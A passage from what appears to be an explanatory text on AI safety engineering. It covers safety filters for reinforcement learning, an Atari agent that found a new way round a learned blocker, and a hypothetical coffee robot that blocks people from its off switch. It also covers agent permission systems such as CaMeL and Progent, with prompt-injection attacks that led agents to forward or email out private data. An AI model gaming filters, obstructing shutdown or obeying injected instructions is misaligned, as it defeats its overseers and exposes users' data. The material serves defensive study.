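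Finding a suitable h is easy for one robot and one line, but Krasowski and colleagues note that it is much harder among moving obstacles. Some researchers design a plausible function by hand or train one on simulated data. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that such functions give no formal guarantee without a proof that a system obeying them stays inside the safe set.

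### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter that can tell safe actions from unsafe ones must also determine what the machine does when the policy would choose an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods for doing this into masking, replacement and projection.

Suppose the coffee robot can drive at 1.5 metres per second, drive at 0.5 metres per second or stop. In the current state, its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then someone steps into the corridor, and only driving at the lower speed or stopping is safe.

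Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy selects one. It sets their probabilities to zero and divides each remaining probability by the sum of the remaining probabilities. For example, suppose a robot's only safe actions are driving slowly, with probability 0.3, and stopping, with probability 0.2. Masking divides both by 0.5, so the robot drives slowly with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.4.

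Replacement lets the policy choose any action and substitutes a safe one if the choice is unsafe. The substitute can be a random safe action or a command from a simple backup controller, such as a full stop. For systems with a fixed list of actions, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* suggests taking the safe action with the highest value under the learner's current estimates.

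Projection also waits for the policy's choice, but it changes an unsafe action as little as possible. If the policy proposes action a in state s, the machine carries out

a* = arg min ½‖â − a‖², over all â in A_safe(s)

Here "arg min" means the action â that makes the expression smallest, and ‖â − a‖ is the distance between â and a. If an action has several parts, projection may change only some of them. For example, if the policy outputs a forward speed of 1.5 and a turning rate of 0.4, and the only limit is a maximum forward speed of 1, projection reduces the speed to 1 and leaves the turning rate at 0.4.

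The methods are equally safe in the corridor example, but they lead to different behaviour.

| Method | Drives at 0.5 m/s | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement with a full stop | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Projection | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The three methods also need different amounts of information and computation. Replacement with a backup controller needs only one safe action, so it suits machines that have little time to compute. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left the problem with no solution. Masking needs all or a large part of the set of safe actions. This set is easy to find for a short list of actions, because the filter can test each one, but hard to find when actions can take any value in a range.

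*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a slippery grid beside lava. Software builds a model of the grid, computes the risk of every action in every square, and masks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. The designer chooses the threshold, so such a mask limits the risk of each step but need not reduce it to zero.

### What the limits cost in performance

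Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two standard control tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a simulated four-rotor drone hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times from different random starting points. All three methods used the same set of safe states.

The drone task showed the differences more clearly. No filtered policy broke the safety limits. Without a filter, policies from the three algorithms with continuous actions (any value in a range) had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 after training. The table gives the average reward after training for filtered policies from four of the algorithms. Scores closer to zero are better. In the table, "replacement" means a random safe action.

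| Learning algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

With the fifth algorithm, SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. Replacement altered 5 per cent of the policy's actions with SAC, and projection altered 52 per cent. Replacement also did best on average across the algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues found it the easiest to implement for continuous actions.

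The ranking is not very firm. Replacement did worse than projection with one algorithm and worse than masking with another, and some scores varied widely between runs (the score of −0.13 has a standard deviation of 0.16). Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a point that is also safe, so safety and performance rarely conflict. The masking method was also crude, because it required the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the box of all possible actions, which can exclude many safe ones.

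Adding a penalty to the hard limit helped. When the agent lost points each time the filter altered an action, it learned to propose safe actions by itself. For PPO with a fixed list of actions, this improved projection's score from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of altered actions from 46 to 2 per cent. The filter kept the drone safe with or without the penalty, so a badly chosen penalty could reduce performance but not safety.

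Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why projection gains from such a penalty. If the limit is 1 metre per second, proposals of 1.2, 1.5 and 3 all become 1 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn that 1.2 was closest to the limit. They call this action aliasing. A penalty equal to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions distinguishes the proposals again, because they lose 0.04, 0.25 and 4 points. On four tasks, including flying a drone and heating a building, Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties or similar corrections usually helped. The exception was a navigation task in which the best route runs close to obstacles, where one of their two learning algorithms did slightly worse with every correction tried. Their results suggest that part of projection's weakness in 2022 came from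 the training, but they did not compare projection with replacement.

Masking for continuous actions has improved more. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) replaced the boxes with more flexible shapes and reported faster learning and better final policies with PPO. Beaudin and colleagues, including the first author of the 2022 benchmark, applied masking to robot arms that pick up and place objects in cluttered spaces. Their method shortens each proposed movement proportionally without changing its direction. If an arm can normally turn a joint by up to 10 degrees in one step but only 6 degrees are safe, a proposal of 10 becomes 6 and a proposal of 5 becomes 3. Projection would leave the 5 unchanged and reduce anything above 6 to 6, so the arm would often work at the edge of a collision. Beaudin and colleagues report that their method reduced performance less than half as much as leading existing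 safeguards did.

Their guarantee is weaker than the one in the 2022 benchmark. The method tests about a thousand random arm positions and accepts a region if, with 99.5 per cent confidence, no more than 2 per cent of it would cause a collision. Over a sequence of ten movements, the chance that at least one accepted region exceeds the 2 per cent limit can reach 5 per cent. The bound also describes the region as a whole, so a policy whose reward happened to favour the unsafe part could collide more than 2 per cent of the time. In the tests, collisions stayed below the expected rate.

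Nobody has rerun the 2022 comparison with the newer methods on the same tasks. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites replacement as the best performer. For an engineer, the ranking matters less than how accurately the filter computes the safe set, because all three methods are safe if and only if that set is correct.

Oh and colleagues proved that hard limits need not reduce performance. If the filter steps in only when an action would leave Ω, an agent trained behind it can reach the highest score that any safe policy could achieve. In simulated tests, their filtered agents committed no violations during training and scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. Stricter filters can reduce performance. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tested masks based on human rules of thumb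 in three planning problems. The masks helped early in training, but overly strict ones kept the agent from learning the best policy.

### A blocker trained on human decisions

The filters in these tests need a model and a precise definition of harm. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried to do without both by training a filter on human decisions. They used three Atari games and defined one event in each as a catastrophe. In Pong, the catastrophe was the paddle entering the zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

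A person watched the agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block in uncertain cases, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block. The blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

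In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not seen. One of them had previously trained on a version of the game that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker still stopped it every time, though this was a simple case.

Road Runner, in which the player scores points while running from a coyote, was harder. Agents are known to learn to die at a precise moment to repeat the first level, where points are easier to get. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames of play, the agent found another form, in which it moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike those in its training data. Deaths rose almost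 to the level of an agent with no blocker.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is 50 times lower than the 0.005 without a blocker but still one death every 10,000 frames.

The method also needs a lot of human time when catastrophes are rare. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds to judge each frame, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 such examples, for a total of about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). If the agent had already learned to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 would have shown an attempt, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

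### The next-best unblocked action

Dying on the first level still earned the Road Runner agent points, so when it chanced on a way of dying that the blocker did not stop, training reinforced that behaviour. The agent did not need to recognise the blocker or work against it. The coffee robot is the simplest example of the same problem.

In Russell's switch-off problem, a robot that leaves its off switch alone has a 99 per cent chance of delivering its cup, and one that disables the switch delivers it every time. Suppose the robot can also keep people away from the switch, for example by parking in front of it between errands, and that this lowers the chance of being switched off from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

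| Policy | Value | Optimal when the designers block |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | 1 | Nothing |
| Keep people away from the switch | 0.998 | Disabling the switch |
| Leave the switch alone | 0.99 | Both of the others |

If the designers remove the command that disables the robot's off switch, the optimal policy is to keep people away from the switch. The block works as intended, but people still have trouble switching the robot off. If the designers also remove the option of keeping people away, the harmless policy becomes optimal.

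Blocking named actions therefore works only when the designers have blocked every harmful policy that scores higher under the objective than the best harmless one. One omission is enough for the safeguard to fail, and better training makes the robot more likely to find it. As Oh and colleagues proved, an agent behind a filter can reach the highest-scoring policy that the filter permits. If the objective is wrong and the filter is incomplete, that policy may be harmful. The replacement rule that picks the most valued safe action has the same weakness, since it ranks the remaining actions by the same faulty objective.

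Removing a command prevents a harm when every route to that harm requires the command. For example, a robot cannot hit anyone at 3 metres per second if its motors cannot drive it faster than 1. Removing a command would not protect the off switch, because the robot can obstruct the switch in many ways using the driving commands it needs to deliver coffee.

In such cases, a limit on reachable states works better. The designers describe the condition they want to preserve instead of listing actions. For example, they might require that the switch works and that a clear path a metre wide leads to it. The filter rejects any action after which the robot could no longer maintain that condition. This rule covers disabling the switch, parking in front of it and pushing a trolley into the path. It also covers ways of breaking the switch or blocking the path that nobody thought of, provided that the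 filter's model can predict the result.

The rule does not cover ways of keeping people from the switch that leave the path clear. If the robot brings a cup to anyone who gets up from their desk, people may sit down again before they reach the switch. Each delivery is ordinary, and the switch still works and is easy to reach. To exclude this policy, the designers would need a filter that predicts what people will do after a delivery, and a definition of which deliveries interfere with their choices.

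## Limiting what a software agent may do

The coffee robot can drive and grip. Suppose its designers connect it to the office's computers so that it can take orders by email and buy beans. They add a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to read the messages and choose what to do next. Engineers use the word "agent" for a language model that acts through other software.

### Acting through tools

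An agent acts by writing a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and gives its details, called arguments. A call to send an email, for example, has a recipient and a message as arguments. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model reads the text so far and proposes a call, ordinary software executes it, and the result joins the text for the next step. Nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance. The agent's action space is therefore the set of calls that the software will accept, and engineers can shrink it without changing the model.

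The simplest way to limit an agent is to list the tools it may use. Without a payment tool, the coffee agent cannot pay anyone directly. Engineers can also narrow its credentials, the keys and passwords that prove what a program may use. A credential that opens only the orders mailbox keeps the agent out of the payroll folder. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises never giving an agent wider access than the person it works for, and preferably giving it less.

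Isolated execution, or sandboxing, means running the agent's commands in a closed-off environment that contains only the files and network connections the job needs. The choice of tools inside it still matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that "find", a standard command for locating files, can also run code on every file it locates. They recommend giving the agent a tool that can only search for files.

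Engineers can require a person's approval for steps that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a deletion. Approval takes time, and people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. The requirement limits the agent only if the software blocks any deletion that lacks approval. Many developers write "always ask before deleting" into the agent's instructions, but Muruaga points out that a model can fail to follow an instruction.

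### The principle of least privilege

These measures apply the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is a permission to use something, such as a file or a printer. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included this principle among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on keeping the users of a shared computer out of each other's data. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces all eight for a university course on computer security.

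Saltzer and Schroeder supported the principle of least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or an error. This reason doesn't depend on there being an attacker, so it also applies to a program that does harm because its designers gave it the wrong objective.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is to list what a program may do and refuse everything else, instead of blocking named actions one by one. Omissions from a list of permitted actions are easier to notice. If the coffee agent's designers forget to permit a tool it needs to order milk, somebody complains the same day, but if they forget to forbid a tool, the agent can use it, possibly without anyone noticing. A third principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, since a limit that applies only to some routes leaves the others open.

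Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance which tasks an agent will have to do. A robot that delivers coffee needs the same few permissions every day, but a general office assistant may have to read invoices one day and book flights the next.

### Built against injected instructions

Most systems that enforce such limits on agents were designed to defend against attackers, not to solve the problem of a wrong objective. They address indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A supplier's email to the coffee agent, for example, might end with a line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A language model receives its user's request and the supplier's email as the same kind of text, so it may obey both.

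Developers can train models to resist an attacker's instructions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard this as a partial defence without guarantees. They consider limits outside the model more promising, because these can hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

Researchers usually test these limits on AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

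### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm.

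1. A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages with labels, called capabilities, that record where the text came from and who may read it.
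3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, picks out the address. The interpreter stores the answer under a label too, and the privileged model never receives it.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it applies permission rules to the call, its arguments and their labels. Each rule is a small piece of code that answers "allow" or "deny".

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the user's files. The program was complete before either model received the message and has no step that forwards files, so the attacker cannot add one. This property is called control-flow integrity. The attacker may still trick the quarantined model into returning a false address for Bob. Only the permission rules can catch that, for example by refusing to send private text to anyone not listed as a reader on its label.

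Published results agree that CaMeL can block nearly all attacks, but differ on how many tasks it still completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as before. In reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its permission rules switched on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text therefore provides only part of the security. The permission rules provide the rest, but they also seem to stop many ordinary tasks.

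Two further attacks in those reruns bypassed the separation itself. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it could do almost anything the tools allowed.

### What happened when agents called other agents

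Many companies now have one agent assign parts of a task to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL still works in that arrangement. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent fetched the data through a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. All three agents ran CaMeL without extra permission rules.

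The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner read the hidden instruction in the summary and added a step that emailed the data out.

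Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner cannot read. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0 per cent with the fix. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest of the five models they tried. Differences in model strength may also explain some of the disagreement over how much CaMeL reduces task completion, since a weak model is worse at writing a correct program before it has read any of the data.

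Another successor adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to prepare branches for many things that might appear on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that these agents kept up to 57 per cent of their performance with larger commercial models, but that an attacker who controls what is on the screen can steer them into a harmful branch of a legitimate plan. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds a check, written in temporal logic, of the whole program before any tool runs.

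### Simpler patterns and adjustable permissions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that restrict what an agent can do once untrusted text has reached it. CaMeL is the most elaborate of the six.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker's text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list and receives no results back | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
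| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading any data | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns, say, yes or no | The answer for that document |
| Dual model | The model that reads has no tools | The values it extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The data that the program processes |
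| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Steps taken before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific applications, much as ISO's standard assumes a machine with a specific application. Their hardest case is an agent that writes software. The safest version they consider reads only formal descriptions of what other people's code offers, with function names limited to perhaps 30 characters. It never reads the code itself or the manuals, so it loses all the explanations and examples that a programmer would use.

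*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a programmable checkpoint between an agent and its tools without changing the agent itself. The checkpoint applies rules that each allow or forbid a tool for certain arguments. It refuses any call that no rule allows and returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

Progent changes the rules as the agent's job changes. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first rules, which permit only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that permit reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model proposes limiting posts to that account.

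If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones refused. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, tests every proposal. Narrowings take effect at once, and anything else needs approval. In the example, the limit on posts is a narrowing, while the permission to read and post is an expansion. If one of the emails contains an injected order to forward the inbox, the agent may try to obey, but no rule allows it to send email.

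With GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent without reducing the number of tasks completed. On Agent Security Bench, another set of tests, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Shi and colleagues got these figures with every expansion approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6 per cent of rule changes needed a decision.

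*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that a malicious tool result may lead the system to loosen them. The solver detects every loosening, but this helps only if the approver refuses the bad ones. Progent's rules also check only a call's arguments. If they allow messages to Alice with any content, they do not detect that the content came from the payroll folder, whereas CaMeL's labels would record its source.

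### When the agent's own objective is wrong

Suppose nobody attacks the coffee agent, but its developers trained it to maximise the number of cups ordered. It plans to email everyone in the building every hour to suggest a coffee.

CaMeL's separation of models does not prevent this, because control-flow integrity means that the agent follows the plan its privileged model wrote, and here that plan is the problem. Rules about where data came from may not help either. In CaMeLoT, for example, a value that the planner writes directly into its program counts as trusted. A rule that allows messages only to trusted recipients would therefore block a message to an address copied from a stranger's web page, but not to one the planner wrote into the program.

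A rule of one email per person per day would work whether an attacker or a faulty objective caused the email, because it restricts the tool call itself. But the agent must not be able to change the rule or approve its own exceptions. This is a problem for Progent, where a language model writes the rules for each task. If the same faulty training shaped that model, it may write rules that allow hourly emails as necessary for the job.

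| Limit | Against an injected instruction | Against a wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| A plan fixed before reading data | Prevents added steps | No protection, because the agent writes the plan |
| Rules about where data came from | Block the flows they cover | Often fail on values the planner supplies |
| Rules that a model writes for each task | Block most attacks | Depend on that model not sharing the fault |
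| Fixed rules that people write | Block the calls they forbid | Block the same calls |
| A missing tool or credential | Prevents direct use | Prevents direct use |
| Human approval | Works if the person spots the attack | Works if the person recognises the harm |

Two designs from 2026 are more relevant to the problem of a wrong objective because they allow for the agent itself being hostile. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), the agent can propose an action that affects the outside world but cannot carry it out. Only a separate program can do that, and it checks the exact request first, so it refuses if the agent changes the recipient after approval. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the design reduced successful attacks from 31.48 to 0.64 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70 to 61 per cent.

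Muruaga, an independent researcher, tested a permission system without relying on the model to misbehave. After the agent's first legitimate call, he inserted the harmful call that a successful attack would have produced. In AgentDojo, the system blocked every attempt to send out private data, whereas between 75 and 100 per cent had succeeded without it, depending on the type of job. Once the system also compared each call with a task description written in advance, the success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for attempts at destruction and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attempts at manipulation. The share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings.

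This is good evidence that the limits do not depend on the model's intentions. It is weaker evidence about a wrong objective, because the harmful calls came from a fixed list. Training can reinforce whatever gets past a limit, as it did when the Road Runner agent found a new way to die. If that happened here, the remaining 12.1 per cent would matter more than the average.

These systems also do not judge whether a permitted action is a good one. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action their rules allow is what the user meant. Muruaga calls this limitation the alignment boundary. His system restricts which powers an agent can use and in what combinations, but does not ensure that the agent uses them well. If the coffee agent may buy beans and its budget allows 50 kilograms a week, it can buy 50 kilograms every week for an office that uses five.

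### Few actions, long reach

A short list of permitted tools does not necessarily make an agent safe, because the number of tools is a poor guide to what the agent can bring about. A coffee robot with the actions "move" and "grip" can spill coffee, block a corridor or knock over a vase, all within a few metres of itself. Adding one more action, "send email", would also let it ask a technician to disconnect its off switch, tell the staff that the building is closed, or order ten thousand cups from a supplier, and most of the new outcomes would happen in places the robot will never go.

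An agent's reach is the set of outcomes it can bring about by taking its permitted actions in any order, including outcomes that depend on how people and other programs respond. An agent that controls a heater with a thousand settings has many actions but a small reach, because it can only make a room warmer or cooler. A tool that runs code counts as one permitted action, but the agent supplies the program, so its reach includes anything a program could do with the available files, credentials and network connections.

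An agent's reach also grows when it can combine actions. Muruaga's main example is an agent that may read confidential documents and may send email outside the company. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent leak the documents. His system therefore keeps a record of the session and refuses forbidden combinations. He proved that it blocks all of them, provided that the list of forbidden combinations is complete. Such a list is hard to complete, because 20 types of action form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A single type can also cover very different actions, as "send email" covers both a lunch invitation and a resignation letter.

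To guard against a wrong objective, designers can remove the command that disables a robot's off switch and use a filter to keep the path to the switch clear. But a robot with email can still write to the technician. Each message is an ordinary use of a permitted tool, and the harm depends on what the technician does next. Engineers can calculate how far a robot travels before it stops, but they have no comparably reliable model of how a person will respond to an email.

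Engineers can also limit what an agent does with a tool by narrowing the arguments the tool accepts. The robot's general email tool could be replaced with one that takes an order number and sends a fixed sentence, "Your coffee is ready", to the person who placed that order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest such templates for their action selector. The robot could still send the notice just as somebody walks towards the switch, but it could no longer write to the technician or the supplier. It also could not answer a question about oat milk, and a business gets more work out of an agent with wider permissions.

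Some tools are hard to limit this way because their job is to produce free-form output. A sandbox can keep a programming agent off the network while it works, but people later run its code elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent barred from downloading a package could write code that requires it and leave the download to the user. Once the code leaves the sandbox, what it can do depends on who installs it and what access they give it.

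## Checking a robot's movement for human contact before it runs

The position of a robot arm a third of a second from now depends on a few known quantities, so engineers can check a movement before the arm makes it and reject any movement that could hurt someone. SARA shield, a safety filter that Thumm and colleagues presented in December 2024, does this for robot arms working beside people. Its name is short for "Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis".

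Reachability analysis computes every state a system could be in at a given time. It starts from all the states the system might be in now and allows for every possible command and disturbance within stated limits. The result is the reachable set. Engineers can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it:

X(t) ⊇ X_exact(t)

The robot may stop unnecessarily if the computed set is too large, and it could hit somebody if the set is too small. The set is only slightly larger than the arm itself when the arm follows a known plan, but it grows quickly with time for a person, who may move in any direction.

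### One control cycle

SARA shield repeats the same check in every control cycle. On the arm that Thumm and colleagues tested, a cycle lasts 6 milliseconds.

1. The policy proposes where the arm should go. SARA shield computes a path to that goal and takes only the first 6 milliseconds of it, called the intended trajectory.
2. It adds a failsafe trajectory, a braking manoeuvre that starts where the short movement ends and brings the arm to a full stop. The arm stays on its planned path while it brakes. The two pieces together form the monitored trajectory.
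3. It computes all the space that each part of the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy until the arm has stopped. For the person, it starts from the last measured position, allows for sensor error and delay, and assumes a speed of up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction.
4. It tests whether any of these spaces overlap.
5. If the whole monitored trajectory passes, the arm makes the short intended movement. Otherwise it carries out the last failsafe trajectory that passed.

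The strictest version of the test forbids all contact. Its condition is

H_j([t_a, t_b]) ∩ R_i([t_a, t_b]) = ∅

where H_j([t_a, t_b]) is the space that body part j could occupy between times t_a and t_b, R_i([t_a, t_b]) is the same for part i of the robot, and ∅ means that they have no point in common. The condition must hold for every body part, every part of the robot and every time interval until the stop, and a single overlap fails the whole plan. Using several short intervals makes the test less restrictive. The arm may pass through a spot after 0.1 seconds if a hand could not get there before 0.25 seconds.

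Suppose the arm moves straight towards a hand at 1 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds to brake at a constant rate. The arm travels 6 millimetres in the intended movement and 150 millimetres while braking. In those 0.306 seconds the hand could travel 0.49 metres. The plan passes if the hand is more than about 0.65 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error. This is the same worst case as in the separation-distance formula for industrial robots, but SARA shield also accounts for where the arm is going. If the arm were moving away from the hand at the same speed, about 0.33 metres would be enough.

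To keep the test fast, SARA shield represents limbs and robot parts as capsules, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. The full check took an average of about 0.4 milliseconds of the 6-millisecond cycle.

### Why one safe cycle leads to the next

An argument by induction explains how a check that covers a third of a second can protect people for a whole shift. Thumm and Althoff (2022) set out this argument for an earlier version of the shield in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*.

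The arm starts at rest, which counts as a safe state. Suppose it begins a cycle with a verified way to stop. If the new plan passes the check, the arm makes one short movement, and the braking manoeuvre at the end of that plan becomes its new verified way to stop. If the new plan fails, the arm brakes with the manoeuvre it already has. In both cases it begins the next cycle with a verified way to stop, or has already stopped, so the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

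| Cycle | Result of the check | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes | Makes the intended movement and stores the new braking manoeuvre |
| 2 | Fails, because a hand is approaching | Starts the braking manoeuvre from cycle 1 |
| 3 | Fails | Continues braking |
| 4 | Passes, because the hand has withdrawn | Resumes its work from a lower speed |

In cycle 2, the arm relies on a manoeuvre that passed the check in cycle 1, before the hand started to approach. The manoeuvre is still safe because that check covered every place the hand could reach before the arm stopped. A person can walk into the arm after it has stopped, but the shield treats a stationary arm as safe.

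Like other safety filters, the shield protects people whatever the objective rewards, as Thumm and Althoff's learning experiment illustrates. Their simulated arm lost one point for every step on which it had not reached its goal. A collision ended the attempt, but there was no penalty for hitting a person. An arm that hit someone on step 3 would therefore lose only 3 points, fewer than one that reached its goal after 20 steps. The shield guaranteed that the arm would stop before any collision, and the arm also learned better with it, because fewer attempts ended early.

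### How hard a robot may touch someone

An arm that may never touch anyone has to stop whenever people work close to it. SARA shield therefore uses power and force limiting, for which ISO 10218 lets engineers limit the energy of a contact:

E = ½mv²

Here v is the speed of the arm and m is its effective mass, which is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. The effective mass depends on the arm's posture and differs from its total mass. Rearranging the formula gives the highest speed that a limit E permits, v = √(2E/m). The table shows this speed for an effective mass of 4 kilograms and a blunt tool. Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms for their arm in one contact test.

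| Body part | Energy limit | Highest speed at 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.81 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.89 m/s |

ISO's standard also has a simpler rule that counts any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms has a contact energy of 0.125 joules, which is well below the limit for a hand but about 14 per cent above the limit for a face. Any arm with an effective mass above about 3.5 kilograms exceeds the face limit at that speed.

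When contact is allowed, a plan passes if the arm's energy would be below the limit in every possible contact. The limit depends partly on whether the arm could clamp the person.

### Clamping and free contact

When a robot arm bumps a hand in open space, the hand moves away, but if the hand is resting on a table, the arm can clamp it against the surface. ISO's standard divides contact into the first half-second, when the force peaks, and a later phase of steady pressure, which matters mainly for clamping.

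The difference between the two types of contact depends on the shape of the tool. These are the limits that SARA shield applies to a hand, with the corresponding speeds for an effective mass of 4 kilograms.

| Tool shape | Limit when clamped | Limit in free contact |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.49 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.49 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.16 m/s) | 2.0 J (1.0 m/s) |
| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.67 m/s) |
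| Edge | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.43 m/s) |

In free contact, the limits allow a wedge to strike a hand with more energy than a blunt tool. Wedges are not necessarily safer, because the two sets of limits come from different sources. Thumm and colleagues took the blunt limits from the ISO standard, which sets them for clamping, and used them for free contact too. They based the sharp limits on experiments on skin damage in animal dew claws, and assume that human skin is similar. The sharp limits are therefore less certain than a figure like 0.375 makes them look.

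To decide which limit applies, SARA shield first treats clamping as possible wherever the person's reachable space touches a table, a wall or a second part of the robot. It then rules out cases in which the arm could not trap anyone, such as when the gap is wider than the body part, based on measurements that cover 95 per cent of people, or when the relevant part of the arm is moving away from the surface. It must check every point on that part, because the nearest point may be moving away while another swings towards the surface. If the arm could trap several body parts together, such as two hands, SARA shield adds their widths and applies the lowest of their limits.

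SARA shield limits the force of the first impact, and engineers have to add a separate system that detects a trapped hand and releases it.

### How much work the arm still gets done

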